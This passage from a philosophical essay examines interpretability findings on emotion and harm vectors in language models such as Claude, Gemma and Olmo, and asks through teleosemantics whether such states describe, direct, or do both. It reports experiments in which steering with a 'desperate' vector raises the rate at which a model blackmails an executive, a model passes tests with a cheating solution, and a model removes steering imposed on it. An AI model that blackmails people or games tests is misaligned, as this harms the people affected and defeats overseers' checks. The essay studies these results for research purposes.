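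The readings without steering fit these results. In one programming task, the "desperate" reading rose as the model's attempts failed and fell after a cheating solution passed the tests. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, the versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings. So the vector seems to register situations that lead to the same behavior the vector can cause.

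These results do not establish what the vector is for. A doctor's hammer can make a patient's leg kick, but the reflex did not evolve for medical exams. Similarly, the desperation vector may cause blackmail as a side effect of whatever role it acquired in training. That training includes post-training, which changed how strongly many of the vectors activate.

### The same vectors in other models

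*Gemotions*, the fullest attempt to repeat the study, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from Google's downloadable model Gemma 4 31B, using 171,000 stories written by another Google model. At all eleven layers examined, a single axis accounted for 32 to 39% of the variation among the vectors. The axis appears to represent valence, with emotions like "happy" and "cheerful" at one end and "terrified" and "tormented" at the other.

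The blackmail results are much weaker:

| Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early snapshot) | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 89% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 91% |
| None | 22% | 86% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 82% |

Gemma's blackmail rates changed in the expected directions, but the model blackmailed so often without steering that the rate had little room to rise. With 100 trials per condition, the three-point difference between adding "desperate" and not steering could easily be due to chance. Subtracting "desperate" would have been more informative because the rate had plenty of room to fall, but *Gemotions* did not include that condition. It also tested only one scenario, on a compressed version of the model.

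Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted emotion vectors from two smaller models. The main axis of these vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The study did not include steering, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed behavior at every model size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Other models therefore contain similar vectors that affect their output, but the evidence that desperation has large effects on blackmail and cheating still comes mainly from Claude.

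### One state or two stages?

Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors' role changes across the model's layers. They call the representations in the early-middle layers "sensory" because these reflect the emotional content of the phrase the model is processing, and those in the middle-late layers "action" representations because they reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to produce.

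The emotion a model reads about can differ from the emotion it is preparing to express. If a user casually mentions ignoring chest pains, for example, a good reply will be concerned. For eight prompts of this kind, researchers compared emotion-vector readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply with readings during the reply. The readings just before the reply correlated more strongly with those during it (0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

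This looks more like two stages than one state in two roles. The "terrified" reading on the user's words may describe the overdose, like the detective's list, while the reading before the reply prepares a worried answer, like the shopper's list. The vectors for the two stages might also point in different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that relations among the emotions stay fairly stable from layer to layer, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy. But in one of the models van der Ben and colleagues studied, the direction that best matched valence changed even though those relations stayed stable.

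However, a signal can both describe and direct even if it passes through stages. A hen's call does both, although the chick hears it before its legs move. The experiments need to show whether one state, at one layer and token position, does both. The preference experiment comes closest to showing this. Readings on an activity's words predicted preference about equally well at all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. The rest of the model therefore seems to use the information at that depth in particular, and the state there both carries the information and affects the choice. The blackmail experiment can't identify such a state because the researchers steered throughout the scenario. Steering only while the model read the emails, and separately only while it wrote, would show whether both stages contribute.

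Another set of vectors resembles the hen's call more closely. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted them from dialogues between two speakers with different emotions. They found separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion, and for any one emotion the two were nearly at right angles. When a user wrote only "Hi, Claude", adding the vector for an angry other person made the model apologize, and adding the one for a frightened other person made it offer reassurance. A single state seems both to represent the other person's anger and to lead the model to apologize.

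The vector for another person's anger could still combine two separate states, one representing that person's anger and the other the speaker's guilt. It overlaps with the vectors for the speaker being sorry, guilty or docile. People often apologize to someone who is angry, so averaging over the dialogues may have merged the two states. The researchers assigned the two emotions at random to prevent this, but they acknowledge that Claude may have written some pairings more convincingly than others. To test whether the vector combines two states, someone could remove the part that overlaps with guilt and see whether the model still recognizes the anger but no longer apologizes.

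### Looking for a common outcome

Desperation led to a threat in one task and a programming trick in another, so it doesn't trigger one fixed response. But by Ward's test, this variety is evidence of directive content only if the different acts serve a common outcome.

Desperation might direct the model to reach its current goal by any means. Blackmail might keep Alex running, and the trick makes the tests pass. But the goal comes from each task, just as a person's desires supply the goal when they act on a belief. If desperation only makes the model more likely to break rules for whatever goal it has, it is more like a lowered threshold for breaking rules than an instruction.

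A more specific outcome, such as escaping a threat, fits the blackmail but not the programming, where nothing threatens the model. It also doesn't fit the model's response when the researchers added "desperate" after the greeting "Hi, Claude". The model begged to be allowed to go to its sick son's school, inventing a goal and a threat that weren't in the prompt. Begging, blackmail and cheating are all things a desperate person might do.

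This suggests that the outcome is text that a desperate speaker would produce. But a purely descriptive state could have the same effect. If the vector represents the speaker as desperate, and the rest of the model generally produces what such a speaker would say and do, the behavior follows even if the vector has no directive content. Similarly, an actor who learns only the fact that their character is desperate will act on it because their job is to play the character.

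A further test in the study supports this reading. The model was given the words "He feels", about an unspecified man, and continued the text. With the "desperate" vector added, it described him as desperate and hopeless and made up evidence, such as his repeated begging. The vector contributed to a description of someone else as well as to the model's own acts, much as the harmfulness direction contributed to answers as well as refusals. By Bauer's standard, this counts against an undivided PPR. The evidence is weaker than it was for harmfulness, because each emotion vector directly promotes its own emotion word, and once the model has written "desperate", the rest of the description could follow from that word.

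Anger may be a better candidate for directive content. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage over Kyle. Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. But both acts hurt Kyle, so hurting him could be the common outcome. To apply Ward's test, researchers could remove the model's email access and see whether it found another way to harm him when steered with "angry".

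*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly concludes that these representations meet some but not all of the published conditions for counting as representations.

### A character's emotion or the value of a situation

Since the vectors come from stories about characters, they may represent how a character feels rather than how good or bad a situation is. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector activates when the model reads Kyle's panicked plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret, and later when it reasons as Alex. Sofroniew and colleagues found no version of the vectors specific to the assistant. They describe the vectors as local, meaning that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words. On this view, the high "terrified" activation for the overdose could represent alarm as the fitting reaction without representing the dose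 as dangerous. Because alarm and danger usually occur together, distinguishing between them would require stories about people who are terrified of harmless things or calm in real danger.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, also suspect that the vectors represent concepts of emotions, not emotional states. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what a person is motivated to do, and they see no comparable reorganization in the model. This is a reasonable objection to calling the vectors emotions, but a PPR doesn't need to reorganize anything. The hen's call is supposed to bring the chicks without changing how they process other information. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats the dispute as empirical. If the vectors only reproduce human patterns, they are evidence of what models have learned to imitate,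 but if they change the model's strategy and later choices, they have a role beyond imitation.

The blackmail results also count against a simple link between value and behavior. Adding the "happy" or "sad" vector reduced blackmail. If "desperate" increased blackmail just by representing the situation as bad, "sad" should have increased it too. A more specific evaluation could still explain the difference. On Cochrane's account, sadness involves registering that a loss can't be undone, whereas a desperate person may still see a way out. Valence matters more when the model chooses between activities, since the vectors whose readings went with stronger preferences were mostly for pleasant emotions.

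Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked more directly for representations of value. They call a representation evaluative if it represents how favorable something is to the model in its current context, such as representing ice cream as good and not just as cold. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict how much each model favored a task. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's direction met their three conditions for being evaluative: it predicted preferences on new tasks, tracked changes in preferences, and altered choices when used for steering. Steering moved the rate at which the model chose a task from about 1% to about 99%.

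With its usual persona, Gemma's readings were 4.52 points lower for harmful tasks than for matched harmless ones. When the prompt gave it an evil persona, the readings for harmful tasks were 1.15 points higher. A separate text-encoding model given the same conversations still scored the harmful tasks lower, so the wording of the prompt is unlikely to explain the reversal. The direction seems to track what the active character favors rather than harm itself.

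The same direction separated true from false statements even when the researchers had already written the model's answer, so the model had nothing left to choose. An imperativist could object that a command to choose one of the two tasks would also meet all three conditions. That command would not apply when the answer was already written, though a command like "more of this!" might.

### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

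Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, varied valence without changing the text. They obtained a valence direction by contrasting passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, with passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. A model then wrote, without steering, six short descriptions of each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers fed the text back in and steered the model only while it processed the descriptions of one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would choose to continue in.

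The text was identical in every condition, so any difference in choice had to come from the activations the model stored while processing it. In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the model favor the steered zone, and steering along random directions had much smaller effects.

When the researchers asked instead which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in each of those five models. If steering had worked as an instruction to name the steered zone, it would have had the same effect on both questions. A representation of the zone as good explains the reversal, because it favors choosing that zone when the question is where to continue, but not when the question is which zone to avoid. This is the clearest case so far of a valence state that works like a description, while the goal comes from the question.

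Berg and Kaiser also rewrote the text so that a woman called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering during her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. When both visited the zones in one conversation, the steering also affected predictions of what a third person, who had seen neither zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, which can influence anyone's choice. So at least one valence direction can represent more than a character's feelings, but this doesn't show that the vector for a specific emotion, such as desperation, can too.

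Their last experiment provides some evidence of a directive role. They gave one model, OLMo 2 32B, a tool that cleared any steering they had imposed, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4 to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in random directions. Avoiding a zone and calling a tool are different behaviors, but both could serve to get less of an unpleasant state, as we would expect if the state carried Barlassina and Khan Hayward's command "less of me!"

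Their theory also predicts that the model will seek out positive steering, since a pleasant state should command "more of me!". When the model had a tool for applying the steering itself, it used the tool in 13.5% of conversations after full positive steering and in 10% after none, a difference that could be due to chance. The removal result may also have another explanation, because the text was held fixed in the zone experiment but not in this one. The model could see what it had written under negative steering and may have used the removal tool because of those words.

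## What training could make a network state's function

Steering with the "desperate" vector makes Claude more likely to blackmail someone, but that doesn't make blackmail the vector's function. On Millikan's theory, a state's function depends on why the mechanisms that produce and use it are still there, so two identical states can have different functions if their histories differ. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine an untrained network whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into activations, are random but happen to match those of a fully trained model. Every probe and steering experiment would give the same results for both networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the untrained network's states would still represent nothing, because no process had put them there to do anything.

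In a second case, a model has had only pretraining but happens to end up with the same parameters as a model that has also had post-training. Its states would have only the functions that pretraining can supply. If refusal gets its directive role from post-training, the pretrained model would contain no instruction to refuse, even though it would refuse the same requests as the post-trained model. An engineer who wants to predict the model's next answer can ignore this difference, but it matters for deciding which of a state's effects count as successes and which are accidents.

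### How training could supply a function

During training, an automatic procedure measures the network's errors with a number called the loss, then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. This method is called gradient descent, and each step has the form

*s* → *s* − η∇*L*

where *s* stands for the parameters, ∇*L* is the slope of the loss *L* as the parameters change, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

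Suppose a single parameter *w* controls how strongly a harm-related state raises the chance of a refusal. Let the loss be (1 − *w*)² and the learning rate η be 0.1. If *w* starts at 0, the first step moves it to 0.2, the second moves it to 0.36, and later steps move it closer to 1. If something then raised it to 1.1, the next step would lower it to 1.08. Training moves *w* toward 1 and keeps it there because that value minimizes the loss, much as natural selection maintains hearts because they pump blood.

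Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) draw this parallel in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggesting that the function of a configuration of weights, the parameters that connect a network's units, is its role in reducing the loss. Activations are computed anew for each prompt, so training can preserve a type of state only by preserving the parameters that produce and use it. A particular activation would then get its function from a mechanism with a more general job, as each new coloring of Millikan's chameleon does.

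Millikan's theory also requires a signal's producer and consumer to be adapted to each other, as dancing bees and the bees that watch them are (Mann and Pain, 2021, *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*). The layers of a network meet this condition fairly well. Each training step adjusts the earlier and later layers together to reduce the same loss, so the earlier ones come to produce activations that the later ones can use.

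### One network and no offspring

Natural selection usually works on populations. Hearts are common today because animals with better hearts left more offspring. Gradient descent instead adjusts one network, which has no offspring. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial difference is that mutations are random, whereas training changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Some authors still look for a population for selection to act on, but their suggestions don't help much. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the random starting weights supply the variety, and that training strengthens useful patterns and weakens the others. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that selection also operates among whole models, since less successful ones soon become obsolete. But weight patterns don't copy themselves,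 and competition among models can explain why a company keeps one model but not why that model has a particular internal state.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection doesn't need a population. Arthur adapts an example from Richard Dawkins, in which a lock has 23 letter wheels and one correct combination. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to find the combination. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes and needs only one lock.

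Arthur proposes three conditions for this kind of selection: a system's features vary, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles recent ones. Gradient descent meets the first because it uses randomly chosen batches of data, the second because it makes smaller changes as the network approaches a good setting, and the third because it takes small steps throughout. Arthur accepts that the variation is not purely random, but points out that the same is true of selective breeding.

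However, lasting a long time isn't enough to give a parameter a function. If a parameter has no effect on the loss, its slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change it and it can last as long as a useful one. The parameter *w* in the example is different because training would restore it after a disturbance. A theory that assigns functions to parts of a network should require that training maintain a part because of what it contributes.

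Shea replies more directly that learning can stabilize a behavior as natural selection can. Someone who practices catching a ball keeps the movements that worked, so those movements are there because they caught balls, even though there was only one learner. This answers the objection about populations. The objection about direction is a little harder to answer, because gradient descent calculates the effect of a small change before the network has been run with it. But later steps depend on how the changed network performs, and the change lasts only if it continues to help.

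Post-training often comes closer to ordinary trial and error. In the method Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, the model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and then train the first model to produce answers that score well.

A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about their paper raised a different worry. People judge what counts as success for a network, just as they do when engineers tune a simple controller until it works, so the network's functions might belong to its developers rather than to the network. But sheepdogs' herding instincts have a function because farmers bred from the dogs that herded well, even though the farmers set the standard. Developers similarly decide which answers to reward, but they don't design the internal states that lead to those answers.

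### What a state has to do to represent something

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information was useful. The information can come through other people. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A model that has only read about poison could therefore have states that represent poison.

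Harding's proposal is closer to laboratory practice. It has three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about a property. A probe that can identify the property in new inputs is evidence of this.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform a task. To test this, researchers would make the property unreadable to every plausible probe, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance drops.
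- **Misrepresentation:** it must be possible for an activation to get the property wrong.

To illustrate the third criterion, Harding imagines a model that marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if the model can misrepresent a noun. *Representation in large language models* rejects this criterion on the ground that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain anything. The criterion is still worth keeping for states that seem to represent harm, because a state that could never misrepresent a harmless request as harmful would not be describing requests as harmful.

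*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task. This may be a fault in a general theory, but relativity to a task is useful for a model whose training has stages with different objectives. A harm-related state might help a model predict text but contribute nothing to its refusals, or the reverse. Harding's criteria concern properties of the input, so they apply only to descriptive content. The corresponding requirement for directive content would be that training kept the state because it brought about a certain outcome.

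### What pretraining could supply

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can still give its states functions that concern the world. People can express the same fact in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the fact than by memorizing the sentences. Pretraining would then favor states that track facts. Their clearest evidence is Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board helps it predict legal moves. They make the claim only for limited domains, since most text follows much looser rules than a board game.

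Harm is less well defined than a position in Othello, but it affects what people write. A forum post asking how to poison a neighbor will probably get different replies from one asking how to poison rats. A state that marked the difference would help a model predict the replies, and pretraining could keep it for that reason. The state would have a descriptive function, because it would help later layers only when it matched the kind of request made.

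Sofroniew and colleagues argue similarly that states representing people's emotions are useful to a model, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. If pretraining kept the "desperate" vector for this reason, its original function was to describe a character, and blackmail would be one of many things the vector helped the model predict.

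A pretrained model also has to predict refusals, since people in its training text refuse things. At this stage, a state that makes "I can't help with that" more likely would be a forecast of what a speaker is about to say. Once developers turn the model into an assistant, the speaker is the assistant, and the forecast helps produce the refusal it predicts. This would resemble an intention, except that the network would reuse a description as a directive, and Millikan thinks the brain does the reverse.

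### What post-training could add

Developers use some prompts in post-training that a model should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. If training rewards the model for refusing, the parameters behind any state that leads it to refuse will persist because they help cause refusals. The state will then have a function, which could be directive.

If training rewarded every refusal, the model could succeed by refusing every request, so its refusal state would not need to describe anything. But developers also want the model to help with harmless requests, so they may penalize needless refusals. Refusing then succeeds only when the request is harmful, so by Millikan's definitions post-training alone could give the refusal state the content "this is harmful, decline". This is the best case for a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR) in a language model, and it depends on exactly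 what the training rewarded.

A state's function depends partly on whether training rewarded particular words. When a model learns from written examples, the loss compares the model's words with those in the example. A state that remains after this training may have the function of producing a stock apology, which would make it a trigger in Ward's sense. When training instead uses a score for the whole answer, an apology, a flat refusal and an offer of safer help can all score well. That favors a state whose function is to get the request declined by any of these means.

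The state's content also depends on the standard the raters followed. If they marked down even answers that broke a rule but could hurt nobody, the state would describe requests as forbidden rather than harmful. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more radical possibility that, because a model's training is so unlike human learning, its states track features of the world that don't match any human concept. "Harmful" could be the nearest word we have for a category that includes some harmless requests and leaves out some harmful ones.

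### Can the second role come later?

Millikan expects PPRs to come before pure beliefs and desires. A harm-related state that began as a description in pretraining and gained a directive role in post-training would reverse that order. But the order is a claim about how minds probably evolved, and her definitions of descriptive and directive content don't require either to come first. She also counts intentions as PPRs, although on her account they gained their second role later, so a state can be a PPR even if it gains its second role late.

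Post-training could connect harm to refusal by making it part of the harm state's function to get the model to refuse. The harm state would then both describe and direct, which would make it a pushmi-pullyu representation. Training could also leave the harm state's function unchanged and build a separate refusal state that responds to it. In that case the harm state would still only describe, and the refusal state would use that description.

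Zhao and colleagues' results fit the second possibility better. In their question task, the harmfulness direction led a model to answer "Certainly" without refusing. The refusal state is more likely to be the pushmi-pullyu representation. Post-training could have given it both its descriptive and directive roles, even if pretraining had already produced a separate description of harm for it to draw on.

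According to Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, a trait's function depends on why selection has maintained it recently, so a trait can lose a function it had long ago. On this theory, pretraining would matter little to a network state's current function if post-training no longer preserved what the model had learned. But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a common method of post-training includes a constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Descriptive functions from pretraining would probably survive this kind of post-training.

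### Evidence from trained models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how internal features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports evidence that the model formed a general "harmful request" feature during post-training, apparently by combining features for more specific kinds of harm that it had learned in pretraining. This supports the idea that pretraining supplies descriptions and post-training puts them to a new use. A feature that responds to many kinds of harm is also a better candidate for evaluative content than one that responds only to fraud.

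The study examined a finished model, so the order of events is an inference from the model's structure. A feature also isn't directive just because it formed during fine-tuning. For example, rewarding refusals might give the model a better description of harm, which a separate mechanism then uses to decide whether to refuse.

A more direct approach is to study checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. In 2026, researchers examined 39 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting point to the finished assistant. They compared harmful requests in seven categories, such as violence and privacy violations, with ordinary harmless requests. At each checkpoint, they computed a harm direction for every category and measured how well it separated new harmful requests from harmless ones, with guessing expected to score 0.5.

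The scores were about 0.9 or higher near the start of training, before the model could have learned what harm is. Harmful and harmless requests contain different words, and even a random network turns different words into different activations. When another language model reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. In a stricter test, the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same sentence structure. The untrained network then scored only about 0.5 to 0.7, and scores generally rose as training went on.

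A high probe score therefore doesn't show when a representation appeared. At the random starting point, the activations already carry information about harm in Harding's sense, but they can't have the function of carrying it, because training has not yet kept anything. The stricter scores are better evidence that the model gradually learned something about harm beyond vocabulary. They don't show exactly when, since scores on some of the other tests jumped up and down between checkpoints and depended heavily on which requests the researchers used.

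The directions also changed, falling into one group from early and middle pretraining, another from late pretraining, and a third from post-training. The shift was especially clear when post-training began. The changes were nearly identical for all seven categories, which suggests that training was rearranging the model's activations in general. The categories never merged into one direction. Privacy stayed furthest from the general harm direction, though it and hate speech moved somewhat closer to it at the start of post-training. These separate directions are compatible with the general harm feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a model can have a state for harm in general alongside states for particular kinds.

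The researchers then used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished model. Without steering, it refused about 32% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from late pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind, while those from post-training had much stronger ones. This doesn't establish that harm became directive in post-training, because the researchers steered only the finished model. An older direction could be less effective just because training had since rearranged the activations. To find out when the directive role appeared, researchers would need to steer each checkpoint with its own direction.

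Sofroniew and colleagues compared readings from emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. The readings rose for subdued emotions such as "gloomy" and "reflective", and fell for more intense ones such as "enthusiastic". The researchers suggest that the mechanisms behind these vectors may be more than leftovers from pretraining, and that post-training could have adapted them to guide the assistant's actions.

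The shift in readings is consistent with that suggestion but is weak evidence for it. Post-training changed how strongly the vectors activate, but that doesn't show it changed what they do. If developers rewarded measured answers, the assistant would become a more subdued character, and vectors that only described the character would shift in the same way. A better test would add the same amount of a vector to the model before and after post-training and compare the effects on its choices. If adding the "desperate" vector made the earlier model write about desperate people and the later one abandon its rules, post-training would at least have changed what the vector can cause.

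### What a record of training would have to show

Suppose researchers saved checkpoints often enough to follow one state from each to the next, even as its direction gradually moved. At every checkpoint they could test whether the state separates harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, and whether later layers use that information. They could also steer the checkpoint along its own direction and see whether the model declines requests by whatever means the prompt allows. The possible orders would leave different records:

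| Order of the roles | What the earlier checkpoints would show | What would change later |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive first | The state separates matched requests and improves predictions or answers about harm, but steering does not make the model decline | Steering along the same state begins to make the model decline |
| Directive first | Steering makes the model decline, but the state occurs with harmless requests about as often as with harmful ones | The state becomes selective for harm |
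| Both together | The state does neither | Both effects appear over the same stretch of training |

A state could direct refusals before it describes harm if the model went through a phase of refusing too much. Early in post-training, the model might learn that refusals earn rewards and decline all sorts of requests, then learn from penalties which ones to accept. Another state could already describe harm during this phase, so researchers would have to test whether the refusal state itself does.

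Even a complete record of this kind would show only when a state acquired its effects. A state might make a model refuse as a side effect of something else that training rewarded, and then refusal would not be its function. To check, researchers could take a checkpoint, weaken the connection between the state and refusal, and resume training both with and without rewards for refusing. If the connection recovered only when training rewarded refusals, that would be good evidence that training maintains the connection because it produces refusals.

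The same method could test the descriptive role. Researchers could continue training one copy of the model with penalties for needless refusals and another without them. If the refusal state stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones only in the copy trained without penalties, the penalties would be part of the reason the state had tracked harm. Developers can repeat a network's training under different conditions, which biologists can rarely do with an animal's evolution, and for a small network this need not take much compute.
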